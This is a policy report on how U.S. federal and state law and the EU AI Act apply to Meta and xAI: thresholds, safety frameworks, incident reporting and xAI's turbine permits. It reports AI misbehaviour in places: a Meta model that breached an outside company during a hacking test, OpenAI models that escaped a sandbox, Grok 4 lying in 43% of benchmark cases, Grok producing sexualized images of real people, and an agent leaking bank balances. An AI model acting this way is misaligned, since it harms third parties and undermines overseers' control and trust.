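Developers also struggle to contest decisions they cannot see. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the June order provides for sharing test results only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for the government to respond to developers. Because the record is classified and no standard is defined, a developer has little basis for arguing that its model should not be covered. Just Security notes that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk.

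This secrecy could hurt or help Meta and SpaceX. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Outsiders would struggle to prove favoritism if the government published neither the standard nor the results.

Publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, which is a reason to keep the tests secret but not the entire framework. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers would at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

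The framework also starts late, because a developer can train a model for months and use it internally for even longer before the 30-day review begins. The model can do damage in that time. Meta, for example, confirmed in 2026 that one of its models had hacked into another company during a test. The Congressional Research Service says that the review may also be too short to find every risk, and that major developers may decline to take part.

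One argument for late review is that a government learns more from testing a finished model than from counting chips, because models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability. The June order also lets developers approach the government about models still under development, but this is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required developers to report planned training. The government could require early reports on clusters and training plans, then use them to decide which models to test before release.

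Several critics want to keep the power to stop a model and give it a firmer legal basis. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the June order a workable basis for regulation and faults it mainly for not being mandatory. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues.

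Anthropic also said, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. But a power over deployment alone would not let the government stop SpaceX from training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 or using it internally.

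## State and European safety laws: how they apply to Meta and xAI

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to developers based on the models they train, regardless of who supplies the chips. Meta and SpaceX therefore have the same duties as a developer that rents chips from Amazon. These duties are mostly to publish a safety plan, assess their own models and report serious incidents.

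### Thresholds, deadlines and penalties

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to exceed that level. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have additional duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

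The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Under the worked example's assumptions, about 3,200 H100s would reach that level in ninety days, a tenth of the number needed for 10^26 FLOP.

The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. Meta has published no figure for its Muse models, but it has more than enough chips to pass 10^26. Both companies also earn many times the revenue threshold.

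| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue for additional duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
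| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model.

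Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. From January 2027 it will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their owners and contacts, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But the penalty for operating without filing the statement is only $1,000 a day.

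California's and Illinois's laws also cover models that a developer uses only internally. The developer has to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it has to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. SpaceX may therefore have to tell California something about Grok-5 before releasing it. The summary does not have to include the training run's size or start date.

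The European rules require less information about internal use and more about compute. They apply to models that a developer offers in the EU and mostly exclude those it uses only internally. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute and time used for training, and provide the records on request. This gives the regulator a compute figure for each large model, although the figure comes from the developer. The Commission can also test a model itself and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

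The penalties also differ greatly in size. A $1 million penalty equals about two minutes of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European maximum would be about $6 billion for Meta and $560 million for SpaceX, based on their 2025 revenue. New York's legislature originally allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

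### Two answers to the European code

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it meets the act's requirements.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the act, and the Commission has said it may ask companies that did not sign for more information.

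xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The transparency chapter it rejected includes a standard form on which developers record a model's training compute, training time and energy use. xAI has to document these under the act anyway, but it did not commit to using the form.

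Signatories to the safety chapter commit to more than the American laws require. They agree to assess risks throughout a model's development, involve outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. On paper, xAI has therefore made more specific safety commitments in Europe than Meta has.

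Neither decision had immediate consequences, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3 and Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply. It is not clear whether the Commission has since used its new powers against either company.

### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and xAI agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Meta released its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release a "moderate" model with suitable safeguards. If a model gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack, Meta would rate it "high" and keep it inside the company until it had lowered the risk. If a model would make possible an attack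 that nobody could otherwise carry out, Meta would rate it "critical" and stop developing it until it had lowered the risk.

Meta replaced this document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework when it released Muse Spark in April 2026. A few months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, reported that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

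SB 53 does not prevent Meta from removing a promise from its framework, though the state can penalize it for breaking one in the current version. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no one has to approve the reasons. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

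xAI was slower. It published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline by another three months. In the meantime, on July 9, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published its finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 (a short document describing the model and its test results) on August 20, six weeks after the release.

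xAI's finished framework is unusually specific. xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The framework also limits dishonesty, because xAI treats honesty as one sign of whether it could control a model. A model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they appear to believe. Grok 4 passed, lying in 43% of cases. Outsiders can check such a limit much more easily than a general promise to manage risk, but this one still allows a model to lie almost half the time under pressure.

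Under SB 53, a delay like the one in publishing Grok 4's report would now be a violation, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law may have had some effect on reporting, since companies that skipped the report used to face only criticism.

### Lobbying and lawsuits

Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In August 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill, Meta announced a political committee to support California candidates who favored lighter AI regulation.

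xAI has gone to court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would expose trade secrets and force it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued.

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over SB 24-205 was more successful. The state passed the law in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The US government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. The law firm Akerman reports that Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, under political pressure as well as the threat from the lawsuit, and replaced it with a more limited one that starts in January 2027.

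Neither company appears to have challenged SB 53 itself. The law would be harder to challenge on the same grounds, because it lets developers redact trade secrets and does not tell them how a model should treat people. But xAI's argument about forced speech could apply to any law that requires a company to publish its views on risk, including all three states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

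### The Meta model that hacked another company

In the summer of 2026, one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test by exploiting a security flaw in that company's service. Meta was using Irregular, an outside cybersecurity testing firm, to measure how well the model could hack. The exercise was a "capture the flag", in which a model looks for hidden text inside a deliberately vulnerable system. The model should have had no internet access, but Irregular had misconfigured the test environment.

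The public learned of this from unnamed sources. Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on August 5 and blamed the misconfiguration, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, notes in its entry *muse spark 1.1* that Meta had not confirmed which version was involved or what happened inside the other company.

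Meta and Irregular must have known about the incident before the public did, but it is unclear for how long. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. This suggests that Irregular had traced the fault by late July, though it may not have told Meta by then. Nobody has named the company that Meta's model attacked, and it is unclear whether that company noticed the intrusion itself.

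In a letter on August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Zuckerberg for a timeline with exact times, including when Meta detected the activity and when it told the affected company. She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency, and whether its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems before. She requested answers by September 7, but a senator's letter does not oblige a company to answer, and there appears to be no public reply.

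The senator and Irregular disagree about how serious the incident was. The senator wrote that the model "departed an environment intended to be isolated". Irregular said there had been no sophisticated attack and no "sandbox escape", meaning that the model did not break through a barrier. If Irregular is right, the model showed less skill than the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The model still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

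SB 53 probably did not require Meta to report any of this. The law applies only if Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, which Meta has not disclosed. Even if it did, the breach would have to count as a "critical safety incident". The definition covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
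- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

No one has reported that Meta's model hurt anyone, did damage on that scale or deceived Meta. KQED, writing about the OpenAI case, said the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of this kind. But the law's text excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit it. Meta's breach falls outside the definition mainly because the harm was too small.

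The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have changed this, since both states define critical incidents in much the same way. Meta might have had to mention the breach in its next confidential summary to California, if it had assessed what the breach implied for catastrophic risk from internal use. The public would not see that summary, and Meta would decide what the assessment covered.

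The European code comes closer to covering the incident. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. Meta did not sign the code. The act itself requires reports of "serious incidents", but defines these by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. If Grok had done the same thing, xAI might have had to tell the Commission within five days, provided Grok was on the European market and the breach was serious enough.

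Shortly before Meta's breach became public, KQED warned about this gap, noting that Meta, xAI and several others had disclosed no such events but that this did not mean there had been none. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That concern is reasonable for a startup but hardly applies to Meta or SpaceX.

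### Grok's sexualized images and Meta's leaking agent

Regulators responded much faster to a different kind of harm. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in very little clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

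Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, 2026. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14 and soon ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images. Later that month the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In February the British and Irish privacy regulators began investigating how the companies had used people's personal data.

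xAI first limited image editing to paying users. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It took about three weeks from the first wave of images to that change.

None of these authorities relied on an AI safety law. The images harmed many people but did not come near SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Content and privacy laws were more useful to regulators, who did not have to know how xAI had trained Grok or on which chips, since X users had posted the evidence publicly and victims could complain. The possible fines were also larger, at up to 6% of worldwide revenue under the Digital Services Act and 10% under the British law.

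Meta's Muse agent has drawn a similar response. The agent uses a virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's data centers, for each customer. An outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into that machine. Meta had not disclosed the flaw before Reuters reported it in September, in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In November, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that the agent had shown people strangers' bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

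These laws work well when a product harms people who can see the harm and complain, but much less well when only the company's own staff can use a model. Three weeks was quick for a product change, but it would be slow if a model were helping someone prepare a biological attack.

### Whether anyone can check what developers report

The main objection to the safety laws is that developers report on themselves, which is also what led Heim and colleagues to turn to cloud providers. Without an outside record of compute, a state cannot easily tell whether a model passed 10^26 operations, whether the developer left a model out of its internal summaries, or whether a training run has started.

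The threshold is a minor problem for Meta and SpaceX, because both promote their models as among the best in the world and have little reason to pretend that the law does not apply to them. Their statements about unannounced models are harder to check. Outside estimates of how many chips they have do not help much, because both have enough for many training runs above 10^26 operations.

California's legislature was aware of the difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

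The Illinois audits give supporters of the laws a partial answer. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published.

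This could include records of compute. An auditor who must judge whether SpaceX assessed all its frontier models could ask for training logs to identify them. But the law does not require the auditor to measure compute, and the logs would still come from SpaceX. The audits also start late and happen only once a year, so a developer could finish several ninety-day training runs between them. The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state also sees a redacted version.

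Irregular's role in the Meta breach is a reason to be cautious about outside experts. Irregular was independent of Meta and knew about the faulty test environment, yet the public learned of the breach from a news report. SB 53 does not require evaluators to report incidents to the state. The Illinois auditor must describe material failures to comply with the law, but Meta's silence about the breach would probably not count as one under the current definitions.

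Employees may be more useful than auditors for revealing a hidden project, because they can report it while it is under way. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Connecticut has adopted similar protections with the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

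The special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Technicians who know how many chips are running and for how long would usually not qualify. General whistleblower laws may protect them, but many of the people who run Colossus work in Tennessee and Mississippi, and it is unclear how far a California employment law would help them. The special protections also do not cover leaks to the press, which is how the Meta breach came out.

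Outsiders can also check whether developers follow their published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading. A group could make a similar complaint about Meta or xAI if the framework commitment in question concerned a released model that outsiders could test.

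A $1 million fine is too small to deter either company by itself. But the Bank of Boston's $500,000 penalty prompted other banks to report, which suggests that a small fine can still change behavior. A developer that made a false statement to a state about its safety practices could also face questions from investors, customers, and regulators that can impose larger penalties.

That depends on states using their powers, and there appears to be no public record of a penalty against Meta or xAI under SB 53 in its first eleven months. New York is preparing to enforce its own law. It opened registration on November 10, and a week later its attorney general announced a special AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Outsiders may struggle to judge the unit's work because incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records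 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California and Illinois also keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries.

The states could rely less on developers' word without involving a cloud company. They could ask developers how much compute they used for each frontier model, as the EU does, and check the answers against the same outside records that could have tested the 2023 cluster reports. That would make it harder for a company to leave a large training run out of its reports.

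## Power and pollution permits: Memphis, Southaven and Louisiana

Developers write the reports that state safety laws require, but other people produce some of the records about a data center's power supply. Colossus 2 needs more than a gigawatt of electricity, and pollution regulators, courts and neighbors have all had a say in how xAI supplies it. xAI ran its own gas turbines in Memphis and then in Southaven, Mississippi, and is now defending a federal lawsuit over the Southaven turbines. Meta is buying electricity for Hyperion from a regulated utility, Entergy Louisiana, which needed a state commission's approval to build new gas plants.

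### Memphis: turbines first, permit later

The local grid could not supply the first Colossus as quickly as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline of the dispute, dates the first sighting of the turbines to June 2024. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, did not require one at first because it treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which was exempt if it spent less than a year in one place.

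In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but the center's thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

xAI had applied in January 2025 for a permit for 15 turbines, and the county issued it on July 2. At their full rating of 16.48 megawatts each, they can supply about 247 megawatts. Two weeks later the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a local group appealed to the county's air pollution board.

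The permit came too late to affect Grok 3, and xAI released Grok 4 only a week after the county's decision.

### Southaven: from three turbines to 69

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in Mississippi. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes the company's correspondence with the state. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to generate power in Southaven. Four days later the department replied that trailer-mounted turbines staying no more than 12 months would not need an air permit. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

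The best record of what followed is an inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement of July 30 between the state and MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that runs the plant. It lists each turbine's type, expected output, arrival date and retirement date. Adding up the entries gives the size of the plant at each stage:

| Date | Temporary turbines | Expected output |
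|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | 364 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 505 MW |
| April 14, 2026 (NAACP sues) | 37 | 805 MW |
| May 9, 2026 | 58 | 1,387 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW |
| End of August 2026, under the retirement schedule | 58 | 1,429 MW |
| January 1, 2027, under the retirement schedule | 42 | 1,197 MW |

The lawsuit did not slow construction. After the NAACP sued, xAI added 32 turbines with a combined output of almost 900 megawatts. The company agreed to add no more after July 15, the day the last two arrived, and to remove all of them by July 2027.

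Outsiders learned of this growth late. According to the complaint, a satellite image from April 7 shows at least 27 turbines, but the state's inventory lists 37 as having arrived by then. The other ten could supply 300 megawatts, about as much as all the computing equipment at Colossus 1 uses. They may have been elsewhere on the property or waiting to be installed. Official notices were also late. *xAI Adds Additional Turbines To Southaven Site* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center learned of 46 turbines on May 6 and 57 on May 15, while the inventory lists 54 and 58 on those dates.

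### Can a turbine on a trailer be "mobile"?

Under the Clean Air Act, anyone building a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year must first get a permit, and must install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. That is almost seven times the threshold. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* puts the figure for the enlarged plant at more than 5,300 tons. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and both figures are for potential emissions, not measured ones. In November, The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX power plant caused local emissions to jump, study finds* reported that a study had linked the plant to a rise in local emissions.

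xAI's main defense is that Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources". Each turbine sits on a trailer and was supposed to leave within a year. The company also says it relied on the state's letter of July 2025. Its motion to dismiss warned that a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from working and disrupt other AI services, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

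The NAACP replies that "mobile source" means something that pollutes while it moves, like a truck or a train. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary, even if it is mounted on a vehicle, unless it propels itself while it works. Mississippi's rules also don't exempt temporary equipment. In May, the NAACP asked the court to shut the plant down until it had permits, pointing out that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, 2026).

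The state has sided with xAI throughout. The July order declares that xAI did not break Mississippi's permit rules, and it lets 13 turbines run past their original 12 months because supply problems delayed the permanent plant. These turbines have equipment that removes much of the nitrogen oxides, and the state says they can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. In return, xAI must report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down. Environmental groups objected that the order would allow another year of "illegal air pollution", according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

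### The federal government takes xAI's side

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. On January 15, 2026, it updated its standards for stationary turbines and noted that they may be mounted on a trailer. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026), this appears to contradict the government's later position in court. In July, Kanu and Wittenberg reported that the EPA's administrator had joined the Justice Department's effort to end the case against xAI (*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026).

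That effort began on June 15 with the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The department argued that enforcing federal law is the president's job, so the government may drop a private group's Clean Air Act case even if the group objects. It also said the lawsuit threatened national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer also asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

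Judge Debra M. Brown rejected both attempts to end the case. On October 19 she let the government join the case but ruled that it could not dismiss the case on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

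On October 30 the judge denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules Mississippi adopted. She also found that private groups suing under the act "are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

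The judge decided only that the case could continue, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* described the ruling as a finding that the plant had probably broken state rules. xAI did lose its main legal argument, at least in this court. It has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and told that court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

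### Where the turbine dispute stands

xAI is replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent plant of 41, which the company says will supply 1.2 gigawatts (Memphis Flyer (2026)). Mississippi's permit board approved it on March 11, after about seven months. The board upheld its decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

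SpaceXAI had removed the first 11 temporary turbines from Southaven by late August (The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The state's schedule allows the other 58 to stay until at least mid-December. The company has connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis (The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*).

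The court has not issued an order on the NAACP's request to shut the plant down. It had scheduled a hearing for August 24 but postponed it, according to Webull, an investor news feed. By early December, seven months had passed since the request, long enough for two ninety-day training runs.

The maximum financial penalty is $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $61 million from August 1, 2025, to early December 2026. Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly that much for a day and a half at Colossus. If the court counted the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would exceed $1 billion, though courts often impose much less than the maximum.

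Mississippi has been stricter about water. It alleges that SpaceXAI began building in Southaven without the required water permits (Daily Press, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, 2026). Two weeks before the state released details, SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million.

### Hyperion before the Louisiana commission

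Meta's power supply went through a slower, more orderly process. In autumn 2024 Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants, mainly to serve Hyperion. The commission, which regulates what utilities build and charge, approved the plants four to one in August 2025. They will have a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts, and Entergy expected them to start up in 2028 and 2029.

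The case gave the public several years' warning of a very large data center. It disclosed the plants' size, rough location, schedule and estimated cost of about $3.2 billion. Opponents could question Entergy's witnesses. Much of the argument was about who would pay. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants can run for 30 or more, so other customers might have to cover the remaining cost if Meta leaves.

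The contract stayed confidential, including the price Meta will pay. The customer was a Meta subsidiary called Laidley, and Meta did not publicly confirm the project until December 2024, after Entergy had applied. Groups that joined the case could see more than the public could, but had to keep it confidential. The commission had no reason to ask which chips Meta would install or what it would train, because neither affects what households pay for electricity.

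Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that Entergy officials have since backed away from promises that other customers will not pay for Meta's power infrastructure. He links to a report by the TV station WWL that puts the cost at $20 billion. That is six times the estimate for the first three plants, so it probably includes later additions for a larger campus.

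At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 2,262 megawatts would supply about 1.6 million H100s. This estimate is a weaker guide to Meta's fleet than the Southaven inventory is to xAI's, because these Entergy plants feed a grid that serves other customers, and Hyperion can also draw on the utility's other plants. Entergy's meter would show how much electricity the campus uses, but utilities do not normally publish a customer's readings.

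### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI uses similar evidence to produce estimates like those quoted earlier for the Colossus sites. It combines satellite images, permits and company statements to work out how much power a site's computing equipment can use. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power each chip needs.

Cooling equipment helps with the first step. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity should roughly match the power its chips draw. If a satellite image shows 200 chillers that each remove about 1.5 megawatts of heat, together they could cool about 300 megawatts of computing equipment. But chillers that look alike from above can differ in capacity, and the owner may keep some in reserve.

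The Southaven inventory makes a similar estimate possible for Colossus 2. In mid-July 2026 the turbines could supply 1,702 megawatts. Assume that a fifth of this was spare or under maintenance, and that the site used 1.25 megawatts for every megawatt that reached the computing equipment, mostly because of cooling. Epoch AI's August figures for the site imply about 850 watts per H100 equivalent. That gives:

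1,702 MW × 0.8 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1,090 MW for computing equipment

1,090 MW ÷ 850 W ≈ 1.28 million H100 equivalents

The result falls to about 860,000 H100 equivalents if xAI could use only 60% of the turbines' output and lost more of it to cooling, with a ratio of 1.4. It rises to about 1.7 million with 95% and a ratio of 1.1. Epoch AI's August estimate was 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100 equivalents, a chip count within this range. The match supports the power estimate but not the chip count, since both estimates assume the same power per chip.

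Not knowing the type of chip adds another error. The older chips at Colossus 1 need about 1,230 watts per H100 equivalent. Someone who wrongly assumed that Colossus 2 used the same mix would calculate about 890,000 H100 equivalents from the central power estimate and about 590,000 from the lowest. The full range is therefore roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million, a factor of almost three.

Some conclusions would hold even with an error of that size. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Even if the true share were three times as high, it would be only about a fifth.

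Power records can also be used to check a company's claims, such as SpaceX's September figure of 1.7 gigawatts for the two Colossus sites. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 340 megawatts for Colossus 1 leaves 1,360 megawatts at Colossus 2, which would need about 1,700 megawatts of supply at the same cooling ratio. By then the temporary turbines could provide only about 1,430 megawatts. SpaceX could not have run all the equipment counted in its figure at once unless some permanent turbines or a large grid connection were already running.

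Thermal images come closer to showing actual use. On October 31, 2025, an aerial photographer found at least nine of the 18 Southaven turbines running, according to the NAACP. Judging by their types, those nine would have supplied 150 to 185 megawatts, about half of what the plant could produce. Regular flights could show whether the load stayed high for weeks, but not what the chips were used for.

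These methods work best for giant sites. The 32,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in ninety days need only about 45 megawatts. A company could get that much from an existing industrial grid connection without building a power plant, so there would be no pollution permit or new chimney to draw attention to the site.

### How far a permit can restrain a developer

Strict enforcement could have delayed Colossus 2 considerably. If Mississippi had insisted on a permit in July 2025, xAI would have waited about seven months for it and then had to build the plant. It could have shortened the delay by finding grid power or choosing another site. The delay would have affected the date of a training run, and perhaps its size, regardless of the model's characteristics.

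Even a complete victory for the NAACP would have no direct effect on how xAI develops Grok. According to Earthjustice, the plaintiffs' demands include an end to unpermitted operation, the best available pollution controls, and penalties. xAI could meet the first two with cleaner turbines and a permit, without changing how it trains its models.

A regulator who tried to use a permit to control an AI model would probably lose in court. Air regulators have to base their decisions on emissions, and the Louisiana commission has to base its decisions on whether new plants are needed and what customers will pay. Judges can overturn a decision that rests on reasons outside the law an agency administers. If Mississippi's permit board had refused the 41 turbines because its members considered Grok-5 dangerous, SpaceX would have had strong grounds for appeal.

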